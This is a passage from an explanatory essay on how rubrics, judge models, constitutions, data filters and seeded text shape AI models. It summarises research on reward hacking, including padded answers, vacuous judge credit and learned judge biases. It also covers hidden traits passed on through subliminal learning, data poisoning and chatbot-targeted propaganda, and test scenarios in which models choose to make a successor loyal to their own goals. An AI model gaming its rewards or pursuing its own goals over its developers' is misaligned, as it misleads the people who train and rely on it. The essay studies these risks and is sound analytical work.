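μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If A and B were the whole group, their advantages would be +1 and −1 under the original weights, and the reverse with accuracy at 5. The size of the gap drops out. An accuracy weight of 2.9 would push the model towards A as hard as a weight of 1 does, and a weight of 3.1 would push it just as hard towards B. Larger groups soften this effect, but a rubric author who hesitates between two similar weights may still be making a large decision.

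A weighted sum can also give different failures the same score. An answer that omits the caffeine advice and one that omits the clinician both score 7/10, so training favours neither. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, add that a criterion's points record how much it should count, not how well it separates good answers from poor ones. If every answer in a group mentions caffeine, for example, that criterion has no effect on the update, whatever its weight.

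Specialists write some rubrics, and programs generate others. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a health benchmark that many of these experiments use. RubricHub is a large collection of rubrics for training whose criteria were generated automatically from reference answers.

### Why rubrics favour longer answers

Accuracy has a tenth of the weight in the example, close to what Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found in practice in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, criteria that penalise faults had 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither class. They also compared how often a model met each kind of criterion before and after training.

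| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement appears | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items appears | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer appears | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A topic appears | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| All criteria that reward presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
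| Something unwanted is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| The statements are correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| All criteria that penalise faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Disclaimers improved most, probably because a model can add the same sentence about seeing a doctor to almost any answer. Accuracy criteria improved slightly, so the small decline in the second group came entirely from answers that included something they shouldn't have.

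The researchers then asked three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to compare the trained model with the original. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Lambert describes the same pattern for reward models.

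Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the imbalance in the rubrics is responsible. A rubric's author can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. When the model met more of the inclusion criteria for a given prompt, its answers tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false barely changed, so the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

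These correlations come from one training run per setup, and the researchers say they do not establish the cause. On HealthBench, where fault criteria hold 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the more balanced rubrics, because the researchers tested the same trained model on different questions. To isolate it, they would have to train two models on rubrics that differ only in this balance.

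The authors all work for Scale AI, the data vendor through which OpenAI hired some of InstructGPT's raters. A vendor gains if developers decide that their current rubrics are inadequate, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which involved an intern at ByteDance, found the same reversal in medicine with a different model, but it proposes a different explanation, that the fault lies in adding up the points.

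In this experiment, the trained model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate physician-written criteria about the central decision in each case, which the researchers kept out of training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, it advised calling an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as the right decision about urgency, and the reminder is much easier to produce.

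The researchers could see this incentive before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing changed it. A model therefore earns a higher reward if it replaces the key advice with an extra medical term.

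They also tested whether length alone caused the loss, but cutting the answers by 42% did not change the physicians' scores. When they kept the criteria's wording but grouped them, so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third of the loss. This is good evidence that the method of adding up points matters, but two-thirds of the loss remains unexplained, so the lack of criteria for faults may well matter too.

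### What judge models let through

Even a well-written criterion is of little use if the judge model gives points to answers that fail it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that their panel of three leading models unanimously found unmet. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it showed no upward trend and stayed between 15% and 28%.

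In about a third of the errors, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. In another fifth, it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the cheap one made roughly seven times as many.

Developers have a reason to use cheap judges, since they need a verdict on every answer at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge only for periodic checks because it cost twenty times as much. The cheap judge's score for a medical model climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. If the stronger judge were merely stricter, its scores would be lower but would still rise with the cheap judge's. The fall suggests that the answers got worse, though the researchers could not fully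 rule out that the stronger judge's own errors changed as the model did.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tests whether a judge's verdict depends on the content a criterion requires. In one case, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

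GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each of 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training. One edit removed everything needed to meet the criterion but kept the generic remarks, and the other did the reverse. The judges then scored the edited answers.

| Judge model | Points kept after losing the required content | Points kept after losing generic remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
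| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Fan and Yoon call such points vacuous credit. The judges did react to the missing content, since the first edit lowered scores more than the second, but they usually gave the points anyway. The test assumes that GPT-5.5 removed the content completely, and any traces it left would make the judges look worse than they are. Still, GPT-5.5 would have to have failed very often to explain figures this large.

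Vacuous credit matters because GRPO compares answers with one another. If one answer asks for the patient's location and another doesn't, but both get the points, the criterion doesn't distinguish between them. The one that doesn't ask can then score higher overall because of other criteria, and if it does, training makes answers like it more likely.

### Biases that a model can learn to exploit

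A judge can also have a consistent taste of its own. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published a simple model of this in June 2026:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term is a bonus for features such as length, flattery or a particular format. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias term while true quality stagnates or falls. In ordinary training nobody can observe the two separately, so the researchers created a bias of known size. One judge scored answers normally, and another added 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen habit. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each of the eight combinations of four habits and two kinds of task, instruction following and health questions.

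The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. The table shows the training step at which this became visible and how strongly the habit was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. The association is measured as an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the habit in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one.

| Task | Habit that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
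|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both tasks, the model picked up a habit sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. Six runs are too few to prove this pattern, but it is plausible because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever accompanies them. This kind of bias would be the hardest to notice, since the habit at first looks like part of a better answer.

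The damage was sometimes severe. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a judge model compares pairs of answers, some of the affected models' scores fell little or not at all. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the same habits. If so, a developer who checks a model with a similar judge could miss the problem.

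The experiment also indicates what someone who controls the judge could do. A hidden bonus for particular words led the model to use them within about 120 steps on both tasks. The experiment did not test a bonus for a brand name or a politician, but the mechanism would probably be the same.

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to find when such exploitation began, using training records but not the hidden scores. The agent detected it in all six runs, and its best version's estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time each missed it in three runs. All six runs contained reward hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

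### Choosing the judge

Language models tend to favour their own writing when they act as judges (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024). In 2025, Li and colleagues described a wider problem called preference leakage, in which a judge favours models related to it, such as those trained on its output. A company that uses its own model to judge its products may therefore favour them unintentionally.

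Under GRPO, even a slight preference in the judge can decide which answer is rewarded. Suppose a group has two answers, with true quality of 0.80 and 0.82, and the judge adds 0.05 to the first because it resembles the judge's own style. The first answer now scores 0.85 against 0.82 and gets the full advantage of +1. As a model improves and its answers become more alike in quality, a constant bias decides more of the comparisons.

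*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a recent paper, tested a model trained with Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, as the judge. After training, a related judge from the same family and an unrelated one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the model's answers on the physicians' criteria. On nearly half of these criteria, the related judge passed an answer that DeepSeek failed, compared with about a quarter before training. Both judges found that the model had got worse, but the related judge found a smaller decline. The model had learned to satisfy one family of judges. This is not self-preference in the strict sense, because the trained model was not either judge's own.

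Unrelated judges can disagree much more. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and almost always preferred the trained one in writing. In science, DeepSeek chose the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90.3%. A developer who picked the judge after seeing these results could report that training had been a near-complete success or failure.

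A panel of AI judges from several companies reduces the influence of any single one. Mahmoud and colleagues used such a panel, and each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. This agreement does not show that the judges are right, because they may share the same blind spots. When checked against the verdicts of medical and scientific experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point scale that weights recognising passes and failures equally. The researchers say human experts agree with one another about as well. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, a modest gap between a cheap judge and an expensive one. The gap becomes much wider during training, because the model learns to produce the answers that the cheap judge gets wrong.

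### How well the repairs work

The simplest fix is to use a stronger judge, though it also applies the rubric's mistakes more faithfully. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, a stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality, and in science it reduced the loss by more. Even then, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of science prompts.

Yang and colleagues instead changed the rubric at each training step, removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria and scoring all answers to the same request on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a list, then no longer earns points every time. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because they are rarely all removed at once. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. The researchers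 therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* then divided each rubric into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives the results for these repairs and for one from Fan and Yoon. The models and tests differ from row to row, so a larger gain does not mean a better method.

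| Repair | Measure | Usual training | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | HealthBench | 27.7 | 31.6 |
| Removing half the criteria at random (Yang and colleagues) | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Removing half the criteria at random (Yang and colleagues) | ResearchQA, a science test | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Grouping criteria (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Physicians' criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
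| Checking evidence and revising the rubric (Fan and Yoon) | PubMedQA, a medical test | 72.4 | 78.4 |

None of these repairs removes the problem. Yang and colleagues' science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with the repair, compared with 21.5 without it. With grouping, the model met more of the detailed criteria than before, but it scored well below the 54.1 it had reached on the physicians' criteria before any training.

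Someone also has to decide how to group the criteria. In the sleep example with accuracy weighted at 1, if the author groups the waking time with the caffeine advice and the clinician with accuracy, answer A gets 6/10 and B gets 4/10, so the answer with the error still scores higher. If caffeine stands alone and the other three criteria form a group, A gets 3/10 and B gets 7/10, even though the wording and weights are the same. In the experiment, an AI model grouped the criteria by the stages of a medical consultation.

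Fan and Yoon dealt with vacuous credit by asking the judge for three scores on each criterion and using the lowest: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Their system also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing, and rewrites unclear ones during training. It improved PubMedQA accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO, depending on the model. Its lead over the best rival training method was only 0.2 to 1.8 points, which could be chance because each result comes from a single run.

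Because of this rewriting, the physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria were not the only people or systems to shape the wording that trained the model. The system revised 4,727 of the 10,448 criteria, though it accepted a new version only if that version agreed better with a panel of judges and passed a review meant to confirm that the requirement was unchanged.

Yazdani and colleagues abandoned fixed weights and borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate a pupil's ability from which questions the pupil gets right:

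probability of meeting criterion j = Φ(a_j × (z − b_j))

Here z is the quality of the answer, b_j is the difficulty of the criterion and a_j is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. Φ is a standard curve that rises from 0 to 1. The system estimates the z that best explains all the verdicts and uses it as the reward. Training with this reward raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary training, and with half as many verdicts it did about as well as ordinary training with all of them. The formula assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this assumption, because completeness improved while accuracy and relevance declined.

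*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training, in addition to using methods such as random removal. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from medical and scientific questions and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. However, Mahmoud and colleagues saw the cheap judge fail in the same way with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### Constitutions written by developers

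A rubric for one request doesn't cover the next, so some developers write general principles for all requests in a document called a constitution. Shan and Shao treat constitutions and rubrics as the same thing at different levels of detail, with a constitution setting out what matters in general and a rubric applying it to a particular request. For example, a constitution might include "Be honest about uncertainty", and the matching criterion for the sleep question might require the answer to mention that people respond differently to caffeine.

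Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced the approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles. An AI model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replaced those of raters in the preference data on harmlessness. Raters still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers chose the principles themselves, much as OpenAI's researchers had written the guidelines for InstructGPT, but relied on fewer people to apply them.

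In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, also written by its own staff, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Other developers also train on fixed principles, and Shan and Shao list OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment (2024) as an example. A few projects have drafted constitutions with public input.

Like xAI's instructions to its tutors, a constitution is a design choice. A conflict of interest is more likely where its principles concern the company's own affairs, such as what the model tells users about the company, its competitors or laws that would restrict it. In those cases the company writes the standard, trains the model to meet it and profits from the result. Publishing the constitution helps because outsiders can look for such principles and compare them with the model's behaviour.

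The text of a constitution doesn't show how strongly each principle affects training. Somebody still has to turn the principles into comparisons or criteria, choose the judge model and decide what happens when two principles conflict. The QA-LIGN method breaks a constitution into separate questions and scores answers on each, which again raises the problem of how to weight and add up the scores. In the experiments with medical rubrics, researchers changed a model's behaviour considerably without changing the wording of the criteria. Two developers could likewise adopt the same constitution and end up with noticeably different models.

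## How training material is selected, filtered and seeded

Guidelines, rubrics and constitutions shape a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2007. The archive also contains a lot of material that developers don't want to train on, including site menus, advertising, gibberish and many duplicates. It is too large to sort by hand, so developers use programs called quality filters to select which pages to keep.

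### How a quality filter works

Many filters use a classifier, a small program trained to estimate how closely a page resembles examples of text that the developer considers good. The classifier scores every page, and the developer keeps those above a threshold it sets. Companies usually treat the details as trade secrets, but the methods used for two open datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, are public.

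FineWeb-Edu comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. To build it, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues first removed adult sites, non-English pages and near-duplicates from Common Crawl (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). This left 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. They then had Llama 3, a model made by Meta, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They instructed it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages.

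The researchers trained a classifier on 410,000 of these scores and used the other 50,000 to check it. They kept every page it rated 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, about four times as many, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Other developers who download the filtered dataset inherit this choice of threshold. *EngGPT2* (2026), for instance, describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu and reports that the filter removed about 92% of the text.

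Penedo and colleagues trained otherwise identical small models on filtered and unfiltered text. The filter raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. It also increased the share of the dataset about education, history and politics, and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. The researchers chose the threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance of benchmark scores, so the people who write benchmarks indirectly influenced which web pages were kept.

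DCLM-Baseline uses a different idea of good text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared several sets of examples of good text while holding the rest of the training recipe fixed. The set that worked best combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of requests and replies for training assistants, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The table shows the average score on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

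| Examples of good text | Share of pages kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Pages that Reddit users linked to | 10% | 34.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 |

Most editors would rank Wikipedia above a Reddit forum, but Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of little use in picking training text. "Quality" here has come to mean whatever raises a model's scores. Filtering for that is defensible, but it can discard good writing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a DCLM-style classifier had given a 0% chance of being high quality and found many to be well written and informative. The classifier may have learned to penalise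 the format of news articles, which are common on the web but rare among the examples chosen as high quality, most of which are questions and answers.

The two filters also lead to models with different strengths. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu gives better results on academic tests and DCLM on common-sense tests. Its developers settled on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM after trying several ratios.

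### Whose writing gets through

A filter that knows nothing about authors can still change whose writing a model learns from. Suppose two groups each supply half the available text, and the filter passes 30% of the first group's pages and 10% of the second's. The first group's share of the finished corpus is

a × p / (a × p + (1 − a) × q)

where a is its share beforehand, p is its pass rate and q is the other group's. With a at 0.5, p at 0.3 and q at 0.1, this is 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%. A second filter with the same pass rates would raise the share to 90%.

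The threshold matters as much as the classifier, because a strict filter magnifies a small bias in the scores. Suppose the scores of both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the first group's average is half a standard deviation higher, a modest gap that leaves the curves mostly overlapping. If the developer keeps the best-scoring half of all pages, the first group supplies 60% of the pages kept. Its share rises to 71% if the developer keeps a tenth, as Li and colleagues did, and to 80% if the developer keeps a hundredth.

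The best-known evidence of such a bias comes from *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), which studied an older filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. To build it, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text, and random web pages as the contrast. The researchers rebuilt the filter from its published description, ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, and matched the schools with census data.

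Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each effect was small when the researchers held the others constant. For example, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point. The combined effect was larger. By the study's coefficients, a school in a fully urban county, in a district where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $800,000, would score about 13 points higher than a school of the same size in a fully rural county, where 15% have degrees and a typical house costs $100,000. These factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so plenty of rural newspapers still scored well.

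Subject matter had a larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets got similar scores, so accuracy seemed to have no effect. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction. The researchers did not train models on the filtered text, so the study shows which writing the filter scored highly but not how much the filtering would change a finished model.

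Later audits suggest the problem extends beyond GPT-3. *AboutMe* (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to compare several filters, and found that by favouring certain topics, the filters also favoured people in certain social roles. The pattern varied with the examples of good text and each filter's design. *AboutMe* also cites a study of a filter for captioned images that excluded data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men more often than data from others. In Penedo and colleagues' own tests, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted tweets in African American English less well than the one trained on unfiltered FineWeb. Auditors cannot always obtain the original filters, so *Data Caricatures* (2025), which examines how pretraining text represents African American Language, had to reconstruct two of them from written descriptions.

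The developers wanted higher scores, and excluding rural teenagers and poets was a side effect that they had little reason to look for. None of these studies suggests that anyone intended it.

### What happens when a subject is missing

Developers also remove text to change what a model can do. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering for safety. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how well filtering works on knowledge related to biological weapons. They came from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute.

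The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from papers on risky biology. The strict version of the filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, which amounted to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the documents added late in training and removed about half as many of them. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

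The filtered models scored much lower on a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to the chosen topics, and did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The experiment is good evidence that leaving text out of the training data has a lasting effect, because the models differed in little besides their data. But filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the question or through a search tool, and an attack that combined further training with supplied text defeated every defence in the study. A multiple-choice test also does not show whether someone could build a weapon.

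The researchers note that their method would work in other fields, and the subject need not be dangerous. A developer could use it to remove criticism of its own conduct from its training data. The resulting model could produce little on the subject, even without a rule against discussing it. No one has documented a developer doing this, but it would be a much clearer conflict of interest than a preference for textbook prose.

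### How text about AI affects an AI model

Training text contains a great deal about AI, from science fiction to research on systems that deceive their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn such behaviour from text that describes it. They trained four models of the same size as O'Brien and colleagues' and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on that text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

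The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make the successor loyal to the developer's goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The researchers had generated documents to match the situations in the first column, but not those in the second.

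| Training text | Situations with matching documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each situation in the first column had about 2,800 matching documents of each kind, so a model could have done well by recalling the recommended choice. Recall doesn't explain the second column, where the good stories still reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%. The bad stories had no effect in that column, which weakens the case that frightening fiction makes AI dangerous.

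The advantage largely survived later training. After all four models had received the same fine-tuning and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Oddly, the model with the bad stories now did better than the ordinary one, so one can't predict a finished product's behaviour from its pretraining text alone. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may correct a habit more easily if the model has seen many examples of it.

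These were small models choosing between two written options, which is very different from an AI agent using real tools. Evidence from agents is harder to find. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in 2025 in which ordinary safety training made a model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. The model had learned to cheat on its training tasks, and its bad behaviour had spread from there. Researchers stopped the spread by adding documents that broke the association between such cheating and being a bad character.

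A developer can apply this technique easily. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, and scores on tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points. An outsider would struggle to do the same, since 1% of the training text in that study was more than five billion tokens.

### Traits that nobody can see in the data

In the experiments on biology and AI, a person who read the documents could see what they were about. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case in which reading the data wouldn't show what a model would learn from it, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) sets out the procedure. The experimenter tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and asks it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter removes any output that refers to cats.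 The experimenter then trains a copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining sequences and asks the student 50 questions about its preferences.

The student often comes to prefer cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one student's answer about its favourite animal: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and a smaller open model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues' filter discarded between 23% and 38% of the number data, so the student picked up the trait despite fairly heavy filtering.

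Researchers disagree about what causes the effect and how far it reaches. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that one group traced it to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly removed the effect. Others argue that it is a by-product of LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In the original experiments, the effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites work in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different designs.

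If the effect occurs outside the laboratory, it matters to anyone who buys or copies model-written examples, which now make up most fine-tuning data, according to Lambert. A vendor could unknowingly pass on a teacher model's leanings, and a buyer who inspected every line could still miss them. A liking for cats is harmless, but later experiments have also transferred hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. The need for a shared base model may be the main practical safeguard, since a buyer can at least ask which model wrote the data.

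### Source lists and licences

Data vendors also influence which sources a model learns from. In July 2025 Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet belonging to Surge AI, a vendor whose workers were helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. According to Price's (2025) summary of the report, *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*, the spreadsheet told workers which websites to use and which to avoid. Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine were acceptable, while The New York Times and Reddit were not. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* adds that the file sat in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider alerted the company.

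Anthropic said it had not known about the spreadsheet, which a vendor had created "without our involvement", according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. Surge AI declined to comment on that point. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a supplier decided which newspapers Anthropic's model should learn from, and Anthropic found out from a journalist. The list's effect on Claude is unknown. Workers used it during fine-tuning, so it does not show that Anthropic excluded either site from pretraining.

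Copyright is a more likely reason than quality for banning the New York Times and Reddit, which were classed as unreliable, though neither company has confirmed this in the published replies. A website can refuse to let AI companies copy its text, or it can sell them a licence. The New York Times is one of the most common sources in the collection of Reddit-linked pages that Gururangan and colleagues used as good text, and Li and colleagues got their best results with posts from Reddit.

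A rich developer can license a newspaper's archive, but the makers of open datasets have to do without it if the newspaper also blocks their crawlers. Suppose independent newspapers supply 60% of the freely available news about a country and state outlets supply 40%. If half of the independent articles become available only under licence, the state outlets' share of the remaining free news rises to 57%. Licensing also gives newspapers a conflict of interest, because they report on companies that pay them.

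### Propaganda written for chatbots

Some outsiders may be publishing text for AI systems to find. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read them. The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is a reason to suspect that the sites are not meant for human readers. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic, describes the intent only as a possibility.

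In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on a test of ten leading chatbots using 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower rate. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to UTS (2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites.

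The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If the network has 20 pages on a subject and 2,000 other pages cover it, the network supplies about 1% of what a chatbot could find. If the story is invented and only five other pages mention it, the network supplies 80%. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have spread, so its questions were more likely to concern data voids. Its 33% figure is a reasonable warning about obscure falsehoods but a poor estimate of how often ordinary users meet Russian propaganda. The later study is small too, and chatbots changed between the two tests.

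Neither figure shows that the network got into anyone's training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and one that cites a Pravda page probably found it that way. The distinction matters because a developer can block a website from search results in minutes but can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), published by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, provides more direct evidence. It reports that Common Crawl contains text from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases a major open model reproduced such text almost word for word, so the text was very likely in its training data. However, reciting a passage on request is different from repeating its claims to someone who asks an innocent question.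 DFRLab also cites research from October 2025 in which a small number of malicious documents compromised even large models.

Ordinary filtering gives only partial protection. Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each of 96 snapshots of the web, but not between snapshots, because doing so had not improved their models. A hundred copies of an article in one snapshot would therefore count once, but a single page that stayed online could be counted again in each snapshot that included it. The quality filter that Gururangan and colleagues tested would not have helped much either, because it did not distinguish reliable from unreliable news.

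### State media in the training text

A government can influence chatbots without targeting them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) draws on six studies to argue that control of the press already affects AI systems through their training text. State newspapers are written for people, but they are free, plentiful and often formal in style. Where critical newspapers cannot publish, there is also less text to balance the state's coverage.

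Waight and colleagues report on their project page that they first found Chinese state-coordinated media in open training datasets. When they continued pretraining a model on this material, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. They then questioned commercial chatbots and got more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Finally, they compared countries.

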